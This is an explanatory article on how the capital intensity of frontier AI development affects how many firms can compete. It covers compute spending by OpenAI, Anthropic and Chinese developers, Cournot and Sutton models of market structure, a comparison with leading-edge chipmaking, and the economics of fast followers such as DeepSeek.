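# Capital intensity and the number of frontier AI competitors

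## What it costs to build a frontier model, and who does

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or close to the best capability of its day, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Companies that train these models are called frontier developers. Training means running very large amounts of text and other data through specialised chips, which adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. The industry uses "compute" to mean both this calculation and the chips that do it. Frontier models have needed far more compute since 2020, and the business's capital intensity (the money a company must commit before it can produce anything competitive) has also risen.

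Some people concerned with AI safety saw an advantage in the high cost of building frontier models. If only a few companies could afford to build them, they might agree to test their models before release or to slow down together. Yet investors have put billions of dollars into new laboratories, some of which had no product to sell. People now disagree about how many companies can compete at the frontier and whether a larger number is dangerous.

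### What the money buys

*The finances of AI*, a collection of figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre, which draws roughly as much power as a million US homes, costs about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers are the largest expense, at 60% of the total cost of ownership. Electricity is a small expense by comparison because it is only part of the running costs, and ten years of those would come to $9 billion, less than a quarter of the initial outlay. The servers would need replacing well before then.

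A laboratory can avoid the initial outlay by renting compute. OpenAI owned no significant amount of compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also compete with it. Between May and October 2026 it also agreed to deals with Elon Musk's SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). Renting spreads the cost over time, but the owner still has to recover it, and renting at short notice costs more. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. It said the purchase was a main cause of its operating loss that quarter (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

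Much of this compute goes to work that customers never see. Before the final training run, which produces the model a company releases, developers run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data and train some models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that, or 9.6%, paid for the final runs of released models. They also checked the pattern against two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

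The sample is only three companies, and the error bars are wide. The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending. Still, the estimates would have to be very wrong for final runs to make up a majority rather than a tenth.

The search matters for competition because a latecomer might skip part of it. If the leaders have already shown which ideas work, a follower should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its spending on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai's share, however, is close to OpenAI's. Epoch AI has noted elsewhere that both firms still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, and concluded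 that whatever they learn from the leaders has not removed the cost of experimenting.

Staff costs are harder to isolate, and Epoch AI could not separate them from Anthropic's other spending when it broke down the company's 2025 budget. The company's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 do set an upper limit. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts total operating expenses at $17.5 billion, including nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. That leaves about $5.5 billion for salaries, share awards, marketing and everything else, so pay was less than a third of the total.

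The last large cost is serving users, since every answer a model gives uses chip time. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

The research part is what economists call a fixed cost, because a developer pays the same to train a model whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Serving costs rise with use. On Anthropic's figures, at least $4.5 billion of its compute over six months was a fixed cost. A rival that wanted to match that research would have to recover the same sum, even if it had only a tenth of Anthropic's revenue.

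### Single runs and yearly bills

Developers rarely publish the price of a training run, so outsiders work it out from the number of calculations. The method that Denain and Wu use is typical:

cost = number of operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10²⁵ operations, on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, needs about 11 million chip-hours if it achieves 25% of that speed in practice. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $22 million. Denain and Wu assume that this percentage, called utilisation, is between 15% and 35% for the main phase of training, and that prices are between $1.50 and $3.00 per chip-hour. Across those ranges, the same run could cost from $12 million to $56 million, and any published figure for a single model should be treated as similarly uncertain.

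The most expensive training run on record by July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as the run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, makes this comparison using inflation-adjusted data from Epoch AI's database of models. The estimate covers chip wear and energy use during the run, but not the experiments that came before it.

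Company accounts show much larger sums. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan (2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). About $19 billion of that spending was on research and development, the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 reported (2026, *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元*). Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors (*Anthropic, Adding It Up*). This is consistent with a separate figure from Epoch AI, which says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, implying about $17 billion for 2025. Anthropic started from a lower base, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives its half-year figures.

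| Developer and period | Compute | All operating costs | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $17bn (implied) | $34bn | $13bn |
| OpenAI, 2026 (planned) | about $50bn | | |
| Anthropic, 2023 | $0.4bn | | |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3bn | | $1.2bn |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9bn | $17.0bn | $16.3bn |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10bn | $17.5bn | $17.0bn |
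| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $0.2bn (research only) | | |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $0.1bn (research only) | | |

Even a record training run is small compared with these bills. A run that cost $500 million would be 1% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. The rest pays for experiments, other models and serving users. An estimate of a few hundred million dollars for a frontier model covers only the final training run, so it doesn't show that any well-funded start-up can afford to build one.

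The two companies' commitments and plans for later years are larger still. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion by early November 2026, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, and some contracts last as long as twenty years. OpenAI told investors in February that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute, and by July it had raised the figure to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). These figures are obligations and plans, so they should be counted separately from money already spent.

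According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all, while training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Better chips explain most of the difference. The two growth rates imply that each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing every year, which is close to the 1.49-fold annual growth in chip performance per dollar since 2023 that Epoch AI measured directly. An older Epoch AI study of 45 models found costs growing 2.4-fold a year.

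The cost of the most expensive training run has grown more slowly than that trend. It rose tenfold between GPT-4's release and July 2026, which is only about a doubling each year. Developers may have found better uses for their money than a bigger final run. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI expected the older pattern to return later. Growth may also appear slower than it was because outsiders cannot estimate the cost of the largest recent runs. Meanwhile, Anthropic's total compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so a developer's yearly budget is a better guide to the cost of competing than the price of any one model.

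### Who was at the frontier in December 2026

Using compute as one measure, Epoch AI placed five developers at the frontier in late 2025: OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the Musk company formerly called xAI. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI, and SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

The order of the five companies shifted during 2026, though all of them kept building or buying computing capacity. In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, close to OpenAI's planned $50 billion. SpaceXAI had the largest known data centre in November, with computing capacity equal to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta was building one that should have more than twice as much by January 2028. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and its partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data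 Insights*. Some of Google's capacity serves Anthropic, however.

Compute is only a rough guide to who has the best model. SpaceX rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which suggests that a company can own chips without being the best at using them. Some of the five probably have less capable models than the others.

Chinese developers come next. Most of them, including Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open model on cybersecurity skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The gap may be wider or narrower in other skills, but six to seven months is short for a company whose research compute, in the latest year it has disclosed, cost less than a twentieth of what OpenAI spent in 2024. The revenue gap is much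 wider, with China's six leading AI firms together earning about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The French company Mistral AI also competes with relatively little compute.

Investors funded some laboratories, including Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, before they had a product. A company cannot appear in a ranking of models until it releases one, so these rankings can omit a laboratory that has billions of dollars and well-known researchers.

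The number of frontier developers therefore depends on how "frontier" is defined. Only the first five spend, or could plausibly spend, at a level close to OpenAI's. If the definition allows a lag of seven months, Z.ai also qualifies, at least in cybersecurity, with other Chinese firms perhaps close behind. Epoch AI's older cost study counted a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training compute at its release, which fixes the number of places and lets one company hold several. Under a fixed compute threshold, the number of qualifying models keeps rising. With frontier compute growing fivefold a year, a run that sets the record today will be a fifth of the record's size in twelve months. Counts at low thresholds also miss many models. Epoch AI warns that the true number of published models at the 10²³-operation threshold could easily be four times its own projections, because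 its database includes only notable ones.

Which developers count as frontier competitors depends on the purpose of the count. An agreement to slow down would have to include every developer that could take the lead if the others paused, which might mean five companies or eight. Preventing misuse of a dangerous capability involves every developer that can offer it, including those half a year behind the leaders.

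How many firms can compete at the frontier depends on costs, revenue and investors' patience. Whether that number affects safety is a separate question, which depends on how companies behave when they have more or fewer rivals, and the effect could be minimal. Someone might believe that the market will support ten developers and see no harm in it, or that it will support three and that three is already too many for an agreement to hold. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments is evidence about how hard the company would be to match, but not about whether having fewer such companies would make the world safer.

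## The view that cost leaves room for only a few firms

People who expect only a few frontier developers to survive base their case on research being a fixed cost. A large firm spreads that cost over more sales than a small one, so it can charge less or spend more on the next model. Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies a single supplier, though most people who hold the view expect a handful.

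### The cost test

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Let C(Q) be the cost of producing a quantity Q, and suppose two firms would produce Q₁ and Q₂ of it. The market is a natural monopoly if, however they divide the quantity,

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) take this test from a 1977 paper by the economist William Baumol, but they reject the label "natural monopoly" for AI because followers can catch up cheaply.

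Suppose that a model costs F to develop and c per answer to serve. One firm can serve all Q answers for F + cQ, while two firms that each develop a model spend 2F + cQ between them, or F more for the same answers. For a research programme like Anthropic's, F came to at least $4.5 billion in the first half of 2026.

Many industries with expensive plants have room for more than a few firms because each plant has limited capacity. Once the first plant is full, a rival can build the second as cheaply as the incumbent could. A trained model has no such limit, because its owner can copy it to another data centre for almost nothing, and only the cost of serving users rises. Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, made a similar argument about machine learning in 2022, writing that the average computing cost of a query "seems likely to decrease continually".

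The test fits AI least well in its assumption that both firms would make the same product. *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses five criteria: product homogeneity, economies of scale, sunk cost, network effects and economies of scope. Frontier AI plainly has economies of scale. It also has sunk costs, since a developer cannot recover what it spent training a model that nobody wants. It is less clear that the products are homogeneous. If customers prefer one company's model for programming and another's for writing, the second research programme gives them a choice, so its cost is not pure duplication.

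### From high costs to few firms

*Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), by the economist Anton Korinek and the technology researcher Jai Vipra, makes the fullest economic case. It separates the large cost of training a general model from the smaller cost of adapting it to a particular use and the low cost of running it. The training cost produces economies of scale. Because the same model can edit text, plan a holiday and find errors in computer code, there are also economies of scope, meaning that one firm can supply several products more cheaply than separate firms could. A specialist therefore has little protection from competition, because a general developer has already paid for most of what it needs to enter the specialist's market.

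Korinek and Vipra concluded that the number of firms a market of a given size can support "is shrinking fast". That conclusion holds market size fixed, but the market is also growing, and they thought it unclear whether investment requirements or expected profits would rise faster.

Vipra and Korinek held this view more confidently in 2023 than they did a year later. When they published *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead, and they thought the market might settle on one producer or a few. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking. The leading models were so close that people comparing answers would prefer OpenAI's best model to Anthropic's, which ranked fourth, only 57.7% of the time. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets*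 (2026) also warns that the structure of AI markets creates significant risks for competition, but it notes that the prices of language models have fallen and that specialised providers compete with the technology giants.

Korinek and Vipra answer that fierce competition can come before concentration. In many digital platform markets, firms entered rapidly and lost heavily for years until most gave up, and the survivors then earned large profits. This is a reasonable account of the platforms, but it also makes the theory hard to test early on, when an industry heading for a shake-out looks much like one that will stay competitive.

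Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar forecast through legal analysis. They expect that in some fields, perhaps many, only one or a few general models will emerge for each broad use, such as language or image generation. One reason is the cost of training. Another is that the first product to win users collects data from their queries, improves, and then wins more users.

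Later events have weakened the data argument. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft took 69% of spending on generative AI in 2023. They presumably had a large share of the user data as well, yet rivals nearly caught up within a year. Korinek and Vipra themselves doubted that user data was the main source of improvement.

Narechania and Sitaraman make a stronger case about the industries that supply AI developers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, and they also build or finance models, so an independent laboratory may have to rent computers from its competitors. Publishing models openly does not remove this dependence, since anyone who runs an open model for millions of people still needs those computers. The publisher can also attach conditions, as Meta did when it required its approval for any application with more than 700 million users.

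A concentrated cloud industry can still support more than a few model developers. A cloud company with spare capacity benefits from having more customers, and Anthropic has grown while renting from all three cloud companies.

### Three, maybe four

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also expects a small group of firms. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026, he compared AI with cloud computing and predicted "three, maybe four" players in each. He distinguished this from Facebook's position, which he attributed to network effects (a service becomes more useful as more people join it). In cloud computing, the barrier is the need for both capital and skill. Someone who puts up $100 billion to fund a challenger is also betting that it can do everything the incumbents have learned to do. If the challenger succeeds, the extra competition reduces the profits that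 attracted the money.

Amodei runs one of the incumbents, and a forecast of few rivals and healthy margins suits a company that needs to raise capital. Patel objected that the leading firms were losing money. Amodei replied that each model could earn back its cost even while the company lost money, because the company was already paying for a much larger successor. He expected margins to appear once the growth from one model to the next levelled off.

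Another Dwarkesh Patel interview, with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, opens with a chapter headed "Two labs will soon control most of the world's compute". The industry would then be more concentrated than Amodei describes, though a developer with a minority of the world's chips might still have enough to train a frontier model.

Amodei offered one argument against his own forecast. If AI models learn to build other AI models, the ability to produce them could spread through the whole economy. Korinek and Vipra conclude instead that the laboratory with the best internal model would improve its next one fastest and pull ahead of its competitors. The size of its lead would depend largely on whether it kept that model to itself, since selling access quickly would give rivals some of the same help.

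### Why a larger market may hold no more firms

Amodei thought that textbooks call his few-firm outcome the Cournot equilibrium. In the model that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, several firms sell the same product. Each chooses how much to produce, taking the others' output as given, and the price falls as total output rises.

Let the price be a − bQ, where Q is total output, and let each unit cost c to supply. When n identical firms have all chosen their best quantity, each sells (a − c) ÷ b(n + 1) units and makes a margin of (a − c) ÷ (n + 1) on every one. Multiplying the two, and writing S for (a − c)² ÷ b, gives

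profit per firm before fixed cost = S ÷ (n + 1)²

S measures the size of the market and doubles if the number of customers doubles. A firm can stay only if its profit covers its fixed cost F, so n + 1 can be no larger than the square root of S/F. Here is the result when S is $160 billion a year and F is $10 billion, which makes S/F equal to 16:

| Number of firms | Each earns before fixed cost | Each earns after fixed cost |
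|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40.0bn | $30.0bn |
| 2 | $17.8bn | $7.8bn |
| 3 | $10.0bn | $0 |
| 4 | $6.4bn | −$3.6bn |

Three firms just break even, and with a fourth, all of them would lose money. If the market grows a hundredfold while F stays the same, S/F becomes 1,600, its square root is 40, and the market can support 39 firms. If F also grows a hundredfold, S/F is still 16 and the market can still support only three.

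The argument depends on whether the fixed cost rises with the size of the market. John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, explained why it might in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A salt producer needs a plant of a certain size, and technology largely determines what the plant costs. A soft-drink company, by contrast, can choose to spend more on advertising, and a successful campaign earns more when there are more customers to persuade. Larger markets therefore give rivals a reason to spend more. Sutton called such spending an endogenous sunk cost because the firm chooses the amount and cannot recover it.

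Sutton compared twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets could become very fragmented when firms advertised little, but the leading firms kept substantial shares even in the largest markets when advertising was heavy.

In AI, research and training take the place of advertising. Amodei described the mechanism without using Sutton's term. He expects developers to settle on spending a moderate share of their compute on training, because each further dollar of training improves a model by less. In his illustration, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, using half to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion in revenue, and half for training. If the company's sales doubled and it kept that split, a rival would have to match $100 billion of training a year rather than $50 billion.

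*Natural Oligopolies* (1983), an earlier paper by Sutton and Avner Shaked, considers markets where products differ in quality. It shows that if better quality mainly raises fixed costs and adds little to the cost of each unit, there can be a limit on the number of firms, however many customers there are. The maker of the best product can then profitably charge a price so low that even the customers who care least about quality prefer it to an inferior product sold at cost. If better quality makes each unit much more expensive to produce, some customers will choose a cheaper version, and more firms can survive.

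Frontier AI meets this condition only in part. Research is the larger expense, but big models also cost more to run than small ones, and some tasks, such as sorting emails, do not need the best model. Revenue is still heavily concentrated among the leaders. Chinese developers earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic, even though the best Chinese open model was only months behind on cybersecurity skills. Politics and distrust of foreign suppliers probably explain some of that gap, so the gap overstates what customers will pay for quality alone.

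Anthropic's accounts are consistent with a market that grew faster than costs for a year before costs began to keep pace. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its revenue rose nearly fourteenfold and its compute bill about fourfold. If the whole industry had grown in those proportions, the Cournot formula would imply room for more firms. In the third quarter of 2026, however, revenue and compute were both a little more than double their quarterly averages for the first half. One company's figures are an imperfect guide, since some of its revenue may have come from customers it won from rivals and some of its compute serves users.

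### The example of chipmaking

The number of firms making the most advanced chips has already fallen in this way over many years. The industry names each generation of manufacturing process after a length in nanometres (nm), and newer processes have smaller numbers. In 2001, eighteen companies had factories that could make 130nm chips, then the most advanced, according to a count by the research firm IBS cited in SVMI's *Foundry Wars Begin*. By 2010, many chipmakers could no longer afford the newest processes and began sending part of their production to outside manufacturers, called foundries.

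The number of leading-edge chipmakers had fallen a great deal by the 7nm generation. Taiwan's TSMC was the only pure foundry making 7nm chips in 2019, according to EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes*. GlobalFoundries, UMC and SMIC had got no further than 12nm or 14nm. That count excludes companies such as Samsung and Intel, which also make chips of their own design. The only companies at 2nm, which entered mass production in 2025, are TSMC, Samsung and Intel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*.

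| Process generation | Year | Companies able to make it |
|---|---|---|
| 130nm | 2001 | 18 |
| 7nm | 2019 | 1 pure foundry |
| 2nm | 2025 | 3 |

World chip sales grew several times over in the same period, but the larger market did not make room for more leaders. Staying at the front also brought in more revenue. Between 2014 and 2019, TSMC's revenue per wafer (the silicon disc on which chips are made) rose by 13%, while it fell by 2% at GlobalFoundries, 14% at UMC and 19% at SMIC.

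Most of the companies that dropped out of the race for leading-edge chips kept making older kinds. The consultant Jonathan Goldberg cites older industry data in which more than 90% of the world's capacity used processes of 10nm or above, well behind the leading edge. Communications of the ACM reported that many customers have decided they do not need the most expensive process. The comparison with chipmaking therefore supports a forecast of few leading AI firms and a larger group of followers.

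Companies behind the leader may also stay closer to it in AI than in chips. A chipmaker trying to catch up has to master a physical process in a factory that costs billions of dollars. An AI developer can learn from published research or train on a rival model's answers, as Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing.

### What the view predicts about entrants

If the view is right, the number of frontier developers should stay roughly level or fall as the industry's revenue grows. A newcomer with one large investment and no revenue should find it hard to keep up. Training costs have been rising about 3.5-fold a year, so money that pays for a frontier training run today would cover 29% of one next year and 8% the year after. The newcomer would then have to raise far more, specialise, or join a company with a large income.

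Several AI startups joined larger companies in 2024. Microsoft hired the co-founders of Inflection AI and most of its staff, and paid $650 million under a licensing deal. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept, and Google DeepMind made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suspected that the rising cost of competing played an important role in these takeovers.

However, they also noted that Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three in their ranking within seventeen months of its founding, and took this as evidence that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough. The view that cost leaves room for only a few firms is consistent with an occasional entrant that has a very rich owner, but it would be hard to defend if several newcomers without one stayed at the frontier through successive generations of models.

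A high cost may limit the number of leaders without limiting the number of attempts. The Cournot calculation gives the number of competing firms that can cover their costs, assuming each knows what it will earn, but investors in a new laboratory don't know that. Suppose they think that a place at the frontier would be worth $500 billion and that a serious attempt costs $5 billion. They would then break even on average with a 1% chance of success. If there were three such places, up to 300 equally promising laboratories could each find backers on those terms. The high cost can even encourage attempts, because it protects the profits of the firms that succeed. Korinek and Vipra made the same point about digital platforms, where the hope of monopoly profits attracted many entrants.

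Supporters of the view can accept all of this, since their forecast is about which companies survive. But the field may take a long time to narrow. The number of leading-edge chipmakers took nearly two decades to fall from eighteen to three. Even if a few AI developers could agree on safety, any agreement they reached before the field narrowed would also have to deal with companies that supporters of the view expect to disappear.

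## The view that capital is plentiful enough for newcomers

A high cost keeps a company out of a market only if the company can't raise the money. Almost no founder could cover $1 billion from their own savings, but a cost of that size stops few well-known researchers when investment funds are competing to back them. People who expect newcomers to keep arriving therefore compare the cost of a model with the funding available and the revenue the model might earn.

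In early 2025 Stephanie Palazzolo, a journalist at The Information, asked why investors kept funding model makers that had no product when cheap models from DeepSeek and others were already threatening the margins of companies that sold AI. Palazzolo concluded that investors must be considering more than projected revenue. One possible explanation is the size of the potential payoff.

### What a small chance of a huge company is worth

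Suppose a new laboratory has a 2% chance of becoming worth $1 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value is 0.02 × $1 trillion, or $20 billion. A price of $5 billion is less of a bargain than it looks, because the $20 billion is an average value for the whole company at some later date, when today's shareholders will own only part of it.

AI researchers expect to receive some of their pay in shares, and every new share reduces the fraction that existing holders own, which investors call dilution. The laboratory will also have to sell more shares to pay for later models. If it sells 20% of itself in each of four later rounds, the earlier holders keep 0.8⁴, or 41%, of their original stake. An investor who wants a return of 15% a year also has to divide a payoff eight years away by 1.15⁸, or about 3, to find what it is worth today.

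| Value to today's shareholders | Harsh assumptions | Generous assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of $1 trillion | $20.0bn | $20.0bn |
| After shares for staff | $16.0bn (staff get 20%) | $18.0bn (staff get 10%) |
| After later funding rounds | $6.6bn (four rounds of 20%) | $14.6bn (two rounds of 10%) |
| After discounting | $2.1bn (15% for eight years) | $9.1bn (10% for five years) |

The last row gives the highest valuation at which an investor would break even on average. Safe Superintelligence was reportedly discussing a valuation of $30 billion in early 2025. With a $1 trillion prize, investors would break even at that valuation only if the chance of success were at least about 7% on the generous assumptions or 28% on the harsh ones. If ten laboratories were each valued at $30 billion, the harsh assumptions would require nearly three of them to become trillion-dollar companies, in addition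 to the existing leaders.

The table leaves out some things that favour the investor. Funds can pay for the first experiments and stop if the results are poor. A failed laboratory may still be worth something to a larger company that wants its staff, as Inflection AI was to Microsoft. The prize could also exceed $1 trillion. But nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance of success from a 0.5% chance when a company has no product, and that difference changes the result fourfold. The arithmetic can explain why investors offer the money even if most of them are wrong about the odds.

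### Why following might be cheap

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, make the fullest case that high training costs will not keep competitors out. They first compare those costs with the size of the market. GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million to train, and some people guessed $1 billion for GPT-5, while OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. However, this comparison counts only single training runs. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development that year, more than its revenue. Goldstein and Salib attribute the industry's losses to investment in research and growth. They may be right, but a rival that wants to keep up has to make that investment too.

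Their next step is that extra training compute brings diminishing returns. Model performance roughly follows a power law:

error = k × compute⁻ᵃ

With a scaling exponent (*a*) of 0.05, close to the value in a 2020 study, ten times as much compute reduces a model's error by only 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times as much. By this measure, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has a model that is only slightly worse. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) extends the argument and concludes that even companies that can scale up far faster than others will eventually have little advantage. That result assumes that models keep learning to predict the same kind of text, but developers now also train them in other ways.

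A small difference in error rate can also matter a great deal in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 90% of the time. *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, rates Chinese models close to American ones on short tasks but much less stable over hours of work. It predicts that catching up on long programming tasks will take another one to two years.

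Goldstein and Salib also cite an estimate from Epoch AI researchers that better methods halve the cost of training a model to a given capability every eight months. At that rate, matching a model would cost an eighth as much after two years. After six months it would still cost 59% as much, or about half once cheaper computing is included, so a rival would need around $250 million to match a six-month-old model that had cost $500 million. To match the best model cheaply after only six months, as Goldstein and Salib say rivals can, a follower would also need better engineering or some way of learning from the leader.

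Fast followers are developers that match the frontier some months later at much lower cost. They limit what a leader can charge, because customers will pay a high price only for tasks that no cheaper model can do. There are also many of them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American leaders with dozens of strong Chinese developers. Fast followers' models have also become more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. By August 2026, they judged Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that had taken Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

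The last step concerns user data, which some antitrust scholars expected to protect the leaders. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct attempts. Goldstein and Salib argue that progress now depends on building good practice problems and that user data is nearly irrelevant. They allow that user data might matter again for jobs a model can learn only in the real world. Huxiu, however, attributes part of the current American lead to data from real users' tasks and reinforcement learning on live work. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute, possibly more than the earlier stage of training, so it may reduce newcomers' need for user data but increase their need for compute.

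If followers can catch up this quickly, investors have less to gain. Goldstein and Salib imagine that in 2045 four leading AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue and keep 1% as profit. At 20 times its profit of $100 billion, each company would be worth $2 trillion. Discounted at 15% a year, that is about $140 billion today, so a 2% chance of becoming one of these companies is worth $2.8 billion before dilution. Goldstein and Salib accept that financiers would earn poor returns in this scenario. An investor in a newcomer therefore needs it to be easy for that company to catch up, but hard for others to do so afterwards.

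### What DeepSeek's figures leave out

The best-known evidence that newcomers can follow the leaders cheaply comes from DeepSeek. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million chip-hours for the model's full training, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The reported hours are plausible, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard scaling rules to V3 and predicts about 2.5 million. But V3 was unusually efficient for its time. According to Willison's *DeepSeek v3*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had used 11 times as many hours on a similar amount of text.

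Other developers have published similarly small sums, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) includes several of them. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reports that DeepSeek later gave an even lower figure for R1, its reasoning model. These figures cover different amounts of work.

| Model | Published cost | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | $5.6m | The official training run |
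| DeepSeek R1 | $0.3m | Reasoning training on top of V3 |
| MiniMax-M1 | $0.5m | The reinforcement learning stage |
| Olmo 3.1 | about $2.8m | Training a much smaller model |

DeepSeek stated that its $5.6 million figure for training V3 excluded earlier research and experiments. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, one of V3's efficiencies, a method for using less memory on long texts, came from work on its predecessor, V2. At Z.ai and MiniMax, the final training run accounted for between 12% and 23% of research compute. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its research compute would have cost roughly $25 million to $45 million.

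The company also needed access to far more hardware than one training run used. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates about $1.6 billion of spending on servers and another $944 million to operate them. DeepSeek shared these machines with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used them for trading, so most of that money should not count as the cost of V3, but it does indicate the resources behind the project. Skill was also scarce. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimates that only three to five other laboratories had used many of the same engineering techniques well.

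Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's published training costs also leave out research, and that anyone can now build a model as good as V3 for about $5 million. Both points are fair, but a newcomer seeking customers in late 2026 has to match much better models than V3, and the research behind those models may not be public.

DeepSeek's next major model gives some support to the idea of diminishing returns. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that uses 49 billion of its parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) for each piece of text and was trained on 33 trillion pieces, compared with 37 billion and 14.8 trillion for V3. Multiplying the two figures for each model suggests that training V4 took about three times as much computation as training V3. At its usual rate, frontier training compute would have grown more than eightfold in the sixteen months between the two models, yet DeepSeek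 stayed within months of the leaders.

### Testing an idea with little compute

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a founder of Safe Superintelligence, thinks newcomers can also compete by finding something new. He told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that research needs some compute but not necessarily "the absolutely largest amount". AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current wave of AI, used two chips. The experiments that produced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 chips from 2017, which he compared to about two modern ones.

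Patel pointed out that people came to trust the transformer because it kept working as they made it larger, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a laboratory with 50 ideas would know which was the next transformer without its rivals' compute. Sutskever answered that the leaders' advantage is smaller than their budgets suggest, because they spend much of their money on serving customers and much of their researchers' time on product features. His company had raised $3 billion and had no product to support. Patel objected that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that larger companies divide their compute among many projects.

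Sutskever's examples are all successes, so they cannot show how often an idea that works on a few chips fails on thousands.

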